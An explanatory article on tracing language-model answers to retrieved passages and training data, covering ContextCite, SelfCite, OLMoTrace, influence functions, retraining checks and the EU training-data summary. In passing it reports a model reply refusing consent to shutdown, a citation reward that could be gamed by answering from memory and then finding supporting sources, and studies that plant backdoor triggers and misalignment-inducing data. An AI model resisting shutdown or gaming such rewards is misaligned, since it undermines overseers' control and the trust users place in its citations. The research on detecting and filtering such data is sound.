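The experiments do show that matching words can determine which passage a model cites. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found something similar inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more or less likely to add a citation.

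Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Copying the activity at the answer itself did not have one of the largest effects. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model cites a document largely because the document mentions the same thing as the question, and that this process may run in parallel with answering. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single short document at a time.

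### Changing the fact in the sources

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answer came from, using a version of Wallat and colleagues' first check. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

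For example, they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model still answered 1037 and cited two of the passages.

Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 14 billion weights. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. The four largest of these six models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. Users therefore can't identify claims from memory by looking for missing citations.

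The rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years to 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly, and it might have used the passage if the date had been right. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test measures resistance to contradictory evidence more than it measures where answers come from in general.

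Small details of the set-up also affect the results. In an early version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The results also show that a model can rely on a passage for a fact it could produce without one. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of those. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, and either might be enough to produce the answer, so the answer may have no single source to cite.

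Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers could not tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail on ordinary answers, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from the passages. The cited text therefore contradicted the claims from memory, and a good support checker should have noticed. The failure seems to be due more to the small checkers they used than to how models choose citations.

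### Removing passages

Researchers can also remove a passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. The simplest version removes one passage at a time:

effect of a passage = log P(answer with all passages) − log P(answer without this passage)

Suppose a system fetches two pages, A and B, for the Moon question. Here are some invented probabilities that the model answers "3,475 km", first if only A contains the diameter and then if both pages do:

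| Pages in the prompt | Only A contains the diameter | Both contain the diameter |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 90% |
| A | 88% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 90% |
| Neither | 27% | 27% |

If only A contains the diameter, removing A has an effect of log(0.90/0.30), or about 1.10, using natural logarithms. Removing B has an effect of log(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02. The answer depended mainly on A, so citing B would misidentify the answer's main source.

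*ContextCite*, a method by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), removes random combinations of sentences from the prompt, with each sentence having a 50% chance of staying on each run. It then fits a simple model in which each sentence raises or lowers the log-odds of the answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability, by a fixed amount that serves as the sentence's score.

In the example, adding A raises the log-odds by 3.04 when B is present and by 2.99 when B is absent, so A scores about 3.0. B scores about 0.2. ContextCite also pushes small scores towards zero, because most statements depend on only a few sentences. This lets it work with few runs, and in one case it needed 32 for a prompt with 98 sentences.

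Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked sentences. Removing them generally reduced the probability of the answer at least as much as removing the sentences picked by other methods, such as those based on similar wording. ContextCite can also detect text planted to manipulate a model, ranking it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The method can give a low score to a page that fully supports the answer if the model would have given the same answer without it. This is correct for a measure of source use, though it may surprise users. But the method can also wrongly leave a statement without a source when it follows from an earlier one. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age may get no source because the model can work it out from the previous sentence.

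ContextCite's 32 runs take about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer. The method also needs the model's probabilities, and Abbas and colleagues note that the leading closed models don't provide these in the form such methods require. Outsiders therefore can't easily measure how often ChatGPT or Gemini uses the pages it cites.

Removing passages can give different results from changing the facts in them. Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could identify the claims that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated from memory. ContextCite scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time gave scores between 0.54 and 0.67 across their six models.

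Removing a passage may still measure source use. Removal shows how much the passage helped the answer, while changing the passage tests whether the model's answer follows it or what the model learned in training. A passage could raise the model's confidence in an answer that would have stayed the same even if the passage had been changed to contradict it.

### When several sources contain the same fact

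Removing one source at a time works badly if another source contains the same information. In the last column of the table, removing either page leaves the probability at 90%, so each appears to have no effect. Removing both reduces it to 27%.

ContextCite would give each page a score of about 1.6, because each matters only when the other is absent. This is better than zero, but both pages get the same score even if the model took the figure from page A and ignored page B. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who developed ContextCite, warn that its simple model may become inaccurate when many sources contain the same information.

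Another approach uses Shapley values, which average a document's contribution over every possible order of adding the documents. According to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), this is practical only for small numbers of documents. It also assumes that the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when a search has collected them for the same question.

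Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often facts are repeated in long documents with charts and tables. In one report, the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections" appears in both a chart and the text on page 7, and again in both on page 34. They found such repetition for about one in five questions in one standard test set.

They then took questions that had a copy and that models had answered correctly, and hid either the official source or every copy they had found. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 86.2% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the official source was hidden, but only 31.0% did when every copy was hidden. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the official source was hidden but became wrong when every copy was. The effect is large, though these figures come from only 25 to 32 questions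 per model.

Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether an answer depends on that fact being somewhere in the document. Yuan and colleagues point out that this can't show which copy the model used. Changing the number in only one copy might help, but the copies would then disagree, which they didn't in the original document.

### Training models to cite what they used

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the removal test into a reward for training. A good citation should be *necessary*, so that the statement becomes less likely without the cited text. It should also be *sufficient*, so that the statement stays likely when the cited text is all the model has. Adding the two measures gives:

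reward = log P(statement with only the cited text) − log P(statement with everything except the cited text)

If only A contains the Moon's diameter, citing A gives a reward of log(0.88/0.30), or about 1.08, while citing B gives about −1.08. If both pages contain it, citing only one gives zero and citing both gives log(0.90/0.27), or about 1.20. The reward is therefore highest when the model cites every copy, even if it used only one.

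For each statement, the model proposes ten sets of citations, and Chuang and colleagues keep the set with the highest reward. They then train the model to prefer these sets to its original ones. The chosen sets tend to be longer, so they add random nearby sentences to the shorter originals to keep the model from simply learning to cite more. Without this step, training lengthened the citations by almost half and made them less accurate.

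*SelfCite* raised a combined score for citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o calculated that score by judging whether the cited text supported each statement, so the improvement doesn't show that the citations became more accurate about which sources the system used. The method also changes only the citations in its training data, not the statements. If a statement came from the model's memory, every set of citations might get a reward near zero, but the method would still keep the one with the highest reward.

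Other training methods directly reward citations that support the answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for research systems in which a language model judges whether the cited text supports each claim fully, partially or not at all. A model could earn the full reward by answering from memory and then finding sources that support its answer.

Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tested, a training penalty based on their experiment. A program would copy words from the model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, and the model would lose reward if its citation moved to that passage. This would probably make models less likely to cite a passage just because its words match the answer, but it would also penalize a model for citing the altered passage when the planted words had helped produce the new answer.

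## How can an answer be traced to training data?

When a model answers from its parametric memory, the prompt may contain no page for researchers to edit or remove. The model learned the answer from its training data, but its weights contain no record of which document was the source. Some methods therefore search the training data for text that resembles the answer. Others estimate how the model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data.

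### Matching the words of an answer

OLMoTrace, the tool on Ai2's website, looks for exact matches. For one of the models it launched with, OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, which cover every stage of that model's training. Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word.
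2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and picks the lowest results, which favours long passages and rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so a 458-token answer gets 23 stretches.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
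5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more credit for sharing rarer words with the question and answer.

Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so Ai2 sorted every position in the training text in advance by the text that follows it. The tool can then look up a phrase in about 40 steps, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, it took 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine without graphics chips.

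GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document 1.82 out of 3 for relevance on average, and judged 55% of the top five documents to be on the right topic. These figures may be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the tool.

A match between an answer and a training document shows only that the training data contained those words, not that the document caused or supports the answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model solving a competition problem wrote out a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line appears in the data from the last stage of its training. The model may have memorized the line, or it may have learned the general formula from thousands of other examples and used it to calculate the answer.

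A document can also shape an answer without sharing its wording. If a model learned from a page that the Moon is 2,159 miles across and converted the figure to kilometres, a search for "3,475 km" would miss that page.

Exact matching also misses text whose wording has changed slightly. This is a particular problem for computer code, where a model can copy a passage and rename the variables. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built a search that tolerates such changes. A small neural network picks the 100 most similar snippets from a database, and a plagiarism-detection algorithm then ranks them by the fragments they share with the generated code. This finds candidates that exact matching would miss, but Gurioli and colleagues point out that it can't establish that a similarity results from memorization.

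### What if this document had counted for more?

*Influence functions* estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less during training. This avoids having to remove each document in turn and retrain the model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

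The score for a document is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Each g is a *gradient*, a list with one number for every weight in the model. Each number measures how fast the loss on that text would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training on a document moves the weights against its gradient, so if the document and the answer have similar gradients, training on the document also makes the answer more likely.

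H is the *curvature matrix*, or Hessian. It describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks weight changes that would raise this loss a lot and allows larger changes that would raise it only a little.

The formula follows from four steps:

1. Assume that training has found the weights with the lowest possible average loss. The average gradient over the training data is then zero.
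2. Give one document a small extra weight, ε. The best weights now shift by a small amount, Δ.
3. After the shift, the average gradient of the original data is about HΔ. At the new optimum, this must cancel the extra pull from the document, so HΔ + ε g(document) = 0. Solving for the shift gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g(document).
4. The loss on the answer changes by g(answer)ᵀΔ, which is −ε times the influence. A lower loss means a higher probability, so the log-probability of the answer rises by ε times the influence.

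With N training documents, adding a second copy of a document corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N. A positive score therefore means that the model would have been less likely to give the answer without the document.

An invented model with only two weights shows why the curvature matters. Suppose that the weights don't interact, so that H has just one number for each:

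| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the answer | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient of document A | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient of document B | 1 | 3 |
| Curvature | 10 | 1 |

Multiplying the gradients and ignoring the curvature puts A ahead:

A: (2 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 7

B: (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 5

Dividing each term by the curvature of its weight reverses the order:

A: (2 × 3)/10 + (1 × 1)/1 = 1.6

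B: (2 × 1)/10 + (1 × 3)/1 = 3.2

Document A mostly affects the first weight, but the rest of the training data strongly constrains that weight. Document B mostly affects the second weight, which can change without making the model fit the other data much worse. With 1,000 training documents, removing B would lower the answer's log-probability by about 0.0032, which reduces its probability by about 0.3%.

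Koh and Liang found the same kind of error in a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the curvature term, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a new 7. Including the term showed that many of these images were harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the new one.

The derivation fits large language models badly because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different sets of weights may do equally well. Researchers therefore use a modified curvature matrix that always has an inverse. The score then estimates the effect of nudging the finished model towards a document while keeping its weights and outputs close to what they were. This can differ considerably from the effect of leaving the document out of training.

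### Scaling influence functions to language models

Before 2023, researchers had used influence functions on models with at most 300 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), working mostly at Anthropic, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. For the largest model, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they approximated it by treating the layers as independent and describing each one with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. They also included only one type of layer, which earlier work had linked to stored facts.

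Computing a gradient for every training document would have taken about as much computation as training the model, and a naive search would repeat this for every answer. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the work. One was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer, but this misses documents related in meaning but not in wording. The other was to compress the gradients of many answers so that they fitted in memory together, then compare each document's gradient with all of them in one pass. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens this way, or roughly 5 billion tokens, which is about a thousandth of what OLMoTrace searches.

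In the answers studied, influence was spread over many documents. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a training sequence would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. No sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight answers plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Influence was still uneven, and for the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

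In larger models, the similarities between a reply and its top training sequences were also more abstract. One test case was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million weights, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated to it; one was about a coalition government in Israel. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

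A training sequence significantly influenced an answer only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. For "The first President of the United States was George Washington", a document would have to mention the presidency before Washington, even though a document with the reverse order is equally good evidence to a reader.

These results describe models that had not yet been turned into assistants. They concern how a reply became one the model might write, not why the finished assistant chose it. Grosse and colleagues also found that sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant. They left such sequences out of most of their examples without knowing whether they were errors. More recently, *Under the Influence* (2026) found that influential documents are relevant on average but do not always have the property the researchers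 were trying to trace.

Influence functions still require a lot of computation. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples. At that rate, scoring the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2 would take more than a century on the same hardware.

Kowal and colleagues also traced a general tendency, such as flattering the user, instead of a single answer, because the tendency may matter more to a developer. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the tendency, and used the gradient of that pattern in place of the gradient of an answer. A simplified version, which only checks how strongly each training example activates the pattern, took 57 seconds. This is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it can't show a user where a particular fact came from.

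### Following the training run or repeating it

Influence functions look only at the finished model. By then, a document that once taught the model something may have a gradient close to zero, because the model already predicts its text well. *Trajectory methods* go back to copies of the model that the developer saved during training. The best known is TracIn, which Pruthi and others introduced in 2020. In its usual form, the score is a sum over the saved copies:

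score = Σ learning rate × g(answer)ᵀ g(document)

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, so each term, the learning rate times the product of the gradients, approximates how much a step on the document at that point would have lowered the loss on the answer. Suppose the product of the gradients is 4 and the learning rate is 0.1 early in training, and they are 0.5 and 0.01 near the end. The early copy of the model then contributes 0.4 and the late copy 0.005, so almost all the credit comes from a stage of training that can't be seen in the finished model.

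This version has no curvature term, so it can produce the error in the two-weight example. It also adds up the effects of the training steps without accounting for how later steps can undo or amplify earlier ones. It needs the saved copies and the learning rates, which the developer may not have kept or published.

The most direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model in the same way and compare the two models' answers. This *leave-one-out* test matches the definition of influence, but it needs a new training run for every document. It also gives little information about facts that appear in many documents.

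*Datamodels* use retraining more economically. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a simple formula that predicts the output from the documents each model received:

predicted output = baseline + the sum of the scores of the documents included

ContextCite applies the same idea to sentences in a prompt, but each of its runs takes only about as much compute as generating one answer. When the method is used to trace training data, each run requires training a model, which rules it out for any large language model.

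Another limitation of retraining is that two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models, because they start from different random weights or process the documents in a different order. Averaging over many runs shows how a document usually affects models trained this way. Finding out how it affected the model that wrote the answer requires a method that examines that model or its training run.

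### Training on the answer

Some researchers reverse the question and ask how training the model on its answer would change its predictions of the training documents. The influence-function formula gives a reason to expect this to work, because swapping the answer and the document leaves the score unchanged. In the two-weight example, B would score 3.2 in either direction.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start with a text that the model has written and make two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, while limiting changes to weights that matter for the rest of the training data. Then they measure the loss on every training passage under both copies:

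score = | loss under one copy − loss under the other |

A large difference means that the model predicts the passage much better or worse after training on its own output. In one example, a model given the prompt "Ancient Rome." wrote that the civilization was "centered on the city of Rome". The top-ranked passage, from the Wikipedia article "Outline of Ancient Rome", contains the same phrase.

Berdoz and colleagues tested this method on two small GPT-2-style models, which they trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and 2 million tokens of old books. The method avoids computing a gradient for each passage, but it still needs two passes over the entire training data for each answer, which they call impractical for industrial models. Its score ignores the sign of the difference, so it can't distinguish a passage that made the answer more likely from one that made it less likely. The method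 also scores each passage separately, so it can miss passages that have an effect only in combination.

### Training a model to name its sources

All the methods so far examine a model from outside. A developer could instead train the model to name the training documents behind its answers. Liu and colleagues mention an attempt at this by Khalifa and others (2024). One way is to attach an identifier to each document during training, then teach the model to give an identifier along with its answer.

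If this worked well, tracing would take almost no extra computation, since the model would write the source as part of its reply. But the developer has to plan for it before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. The identifier is also just generated text. A model could learn which identifier goes with a topic separately from learning the fact, then attach a plausible one to an answer that came from elsewhere, much as models do when they cite retrieved pages. For a fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as the Moon's diameter, naming one of them would be close to arbitrary even if the model reported its sources correctly.

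### Comparing the methods

| Method | What a top result means | What it picks out | What the tester needs | Work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The document contains the same words | Phrases and the documents around them | All the training data, already indexed | Seconds |
| Influence functions | Giving the document more weight would probably make the answer more likely | Documents or passages | Weights and training data | A gradient for every candidate document, which several answers can share |
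| Trajectory methods | Training steps on the document probably made the answer more likely | Documents or passages | Saved copies of the model, learning rates and training data | Gradients at every saved copy |
| Retraining | Models trained with the document are more likely to give the answer | Documents or groups of documents | Training data and the full training recipe | Low once the models exist, but each one needs its own training run |
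| Training on the answer | Learning the answer changes how well the model predicts the document | Passages of any length | Weights and training data | Two passes over all the data |
| Training to cite | The model associates the document with the answer | Whatever has an identifier | Control of training | Almost none |

Text matching is the only method for existing models that is fast enough to show users a result while they wait, but it gives the least information about causes. Methods also rank training documents differently, so a result means little unless the person reporting it says which method they used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about a document.

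### Why do users of closed models rarely get this layer?

Outsiders can't run any of these methods on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because they have neither the weights nor the training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stand-in models could make up for the missing weights. The researchers trained the stand-ins on the same data as a target model, used them to score the training examples, and checked how well the scores predicted the outputs of copies of the target retrained on 50 random subsets of that data. A result of 0 means the predictions were unrelated to the retrained models' outputs, and 1 means they ranked those outputs perfectly.

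With GPT-2 as the target, GPT-2 itself scored 0.169, a stand-in of the same type with two-thirds of the weights scored 0.165, and one with 3% of the weights scored 0.104. The stand-in's design mattered more than its size. For an image classifier, a deeper version of the same design scored 0.277, while a different design with almost the same number of weights scored 0.099. Training the stand-ins to imitate the target's outputs barely helped, so querying a closed model probably doesn't make up for not knowing how its developer built it.

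Even the best GPT-2 score is low. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the outsider has the training data. Users of closed models don't, so they have no documents to rank.

The companies themselves don't face these obstacles. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can work for any model if the provider has its full training data, and Ai2 runs it on ordinary cloud servers with 40 terabytes of disk space. A larger company could surely afford that, but it may be unwilling to reveal data that it treats as a trade secret. Liu and colleagues also warn that such a tool makes copyrighted, personal and toxic material in the training data easier to find, so a company that scraped much of the web has a good reason not to offer one.

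### The European Union's summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose something about their training data, but not at the level of an answer. Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

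- general information about the developer, the model and the types of data, with the amount of each type given only as one of three very broad ranges
- the main sources, including large public datasets and a list of the web domains that supplied the most content
- how the developer handled matters such as copyright and illegal material.

For scraped web pages, the list must cover the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The developer does not have to name individual pages or works, or give the exact mix of sources. Private datasets from third parties need only a general description unless their use is already public. The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets.

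The summary is the same for every answer the model gives. If it lists nasa.gov, a user can tell that the developer took a lot of text from that site, but not whether the Moon fact sheet was included or whether the model would have given a different diameter without it. A domain missing from the list may still be in the training data, because the developer doesn't have to list the other 90% of domains. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

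Developers also do not have to describe in the summary the documents that a system retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The Commission acknowledges that such documents may significantly influence the output and lets developers describe them voluntarily. A search-based system's answer about the Moon could therefore depend entirely on a page that the developer did not have to include in the summary.

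According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. The office checks whether a developer has filled in the summary template properly, not whether a particular work was in the training data.

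## How do researchers check a training-data attribution?

The ideal way to check whether a page influenced the answer "3,475 km" is the leave-one-out test, in which researchers retrain the model without the page and ask the same question.

### Retraining without one document

Retraining a large model without one document to check an attribution takes too much computation to be practical. It is practical for small models, but the results are hard to interpret because removing a single document usually matters less than the chance differences between training runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the effect of removing one example often varied between runs by more than the average size of the effect.

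In the two-weight example, removing document B lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.0032. Suppose the log-probability also varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. To measure the effect with a standard error of half its size, a researcher would need about 7,800 runs with the document and 7,800 without it.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) could predict the effects of removing single examples from a small network's training data, but only after averaging over a very large number of runs. The attribution scores are noisy too. *f-INE* (2025) warns that they are very sensitive to details such as the order of the data, so removing the examples with high scores may not change the next model predictably.

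### The linear datamodeling score

Removing half the training data has a much larger effect than removing one page. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced, takes advantage of this:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, usually containing half of it.
2. Train several models on each subset and average their outputs for one question.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in it.
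4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the rankings.
5. Repeat for other questions and average the results.

Here is an invented example with four documents, to which an attribution method has given scores of 5 (A), 3 (B), 1 (C) and 0 (D):

| Documents in the subset | Predicted: sum of scores | Actual: probability of "3,475 km" | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
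|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 62% | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 6 | 41% | 2 | 3 |
| B and D | 3 | 48% | 3 | 2 |
| C and D | 1 | 20% | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0. With n subsets, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8

Four subsets are far too few, since a random ranking would score 0.8 or more one time in six. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets with five training runs on each, for a total of 500 runs.

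In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million weights) 20 times on each of 400 subsets of the training data. They used the results to test EK-FAC, the version of influence functions that Grosse and colleagues had used on much larger models. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.464 with the actual results, so they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the actual ranks.

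Noise in training lowers the score even if the attributions are perfect. For an ordinary correlation, the relationship is

measured score = noise-free score ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the data. For an image classifier, Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 3.43. A perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, λ was only 0.39, probably in part because every run started from the same pretrained model. By estimating the noise and correcting for it, they could reproduce a standard five-run score with two to five times fewer runs.

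The LDS also assumes that the effect of a group of documents is the sum of their individual effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model whose direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retraining results. When the researchers reduced the model to one score per example and added the scores, the correlation fell to 0.386. The assumption matters for facts that appear in several documents. If ten documents give the Moon's diameter and any one of them is enough to teach it, a random half of a large dataset will contain at least one about 99.9% of the time. The answer will then hardly vary between subsets, so there will be almost no variation to predict.

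An attribution method can have a low LDS and still rank the top documents correctly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that one badly calibrated score can distort the sums. Removing only the highest-ranked documents and retraining is less vulnerable to this, and is closer to what a user who sees ten documents wants to know.

### Cheaper checks

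Researchers can avoid retraining from scratch by training the finished model a little further on the documents a method ranks highest and measuring how much the loss on the answer changes. Berdoz and colleagues used this *tail-patch* test to evaluate their attribution method, which trains on the answer. To validate the test, they also retrained small models from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages. They consider the tail-patch test a meaningful substitute for retraining, though they compared the two for only four texts.

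A document can pass the tail-patch test even if it didn't contribute to the model's original answer. For example, further training on a page that gives the Moon's diameter would probably make the right answer more likely, even if the model had originally learned the figure elsewhere.

Researchers can also plant documents, so that they know which ones taught the model a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. If N documents taught a fact, a method's score was the share of them that it placed in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, EK-FAC's score fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The score of TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents written in the same format as the questions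 reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over all the tokens in a document, which obscures the few that carry the fact. They raised the share recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points by using a different loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens.

BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, did well throughout because the planted documents contained distinctive words that also appeared in the questions. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it can't measure influence. Success on a test like this therefore doesn't show that a method can detect causes.

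The same caution applies to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Planted examples made up at least 98% of the top 100 results from their own method, compared with 0.3% to 56% for the other methods. They also planted examples with a hidden trigger that made the model misbehave, and in that test no other method reached 10%. Their method ranks examples by how similar the model's internal activity is, which may be enough to recognize a group of examples all planted for the same purpose.

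### Removing examples from fine-tuning

Researchers can also remove the named examples from the fine-tuning data and repeat only the fine-tuning. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported doing this with OLMo-3 7B in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, ranked the examples by their apparent contribution to each of seven behaviours, and retrained without the top 10% or 25%. Their ranking methods included EK-FAC, detectors of internal activity and a language model that read each example.

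For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. About 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say such things less often. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the data did not reduce the share of answers that used it.

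The attribution methods may not be entirely to blame. Training on coding problems alone also brought out these behaviours, some of them less strongly. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of them before fine-tuning, in which case there would not be a small set of responsible examples to find. They also used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, so full training might give different results.

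In a separate test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally, with 6,000 harmless ones. They then removed half the data:

| How they chose what to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
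| Trained detector of internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the planted bad examples than the comparison of internal activity did, but removing the examples it selected helped much less. The number of planted examples a method finds is therefore an imperfect guide to the effect of removing the examples it selects.

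### What do influence functions estimate?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), by Basu, Pope and Feizi, found that influence-function estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the training settings and the choice of test example.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the estimates were mostly accurate answers to a different question. They identified three main differences between retraining and what influence functions estimate:

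- Retraining starts from the original random weights, while influence functions start from the finished model.
- Influence functions include a term that keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- Developers usually stop training early, so training the model again without an example also captures the effect of further learning from the rest of the data.

Influence functions come closer to estimating the effect of nudging the finished model away from one example. Bae and colleagues call the result the *proximal Bregman response function*. They removed one training example at a time from image classifiers, 20 times for each network, and compared the estimates with three versions of the truth. The table gives rank correlations:

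| Network | Retrained from the original weights | Retrained from the finished weights | Nudged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
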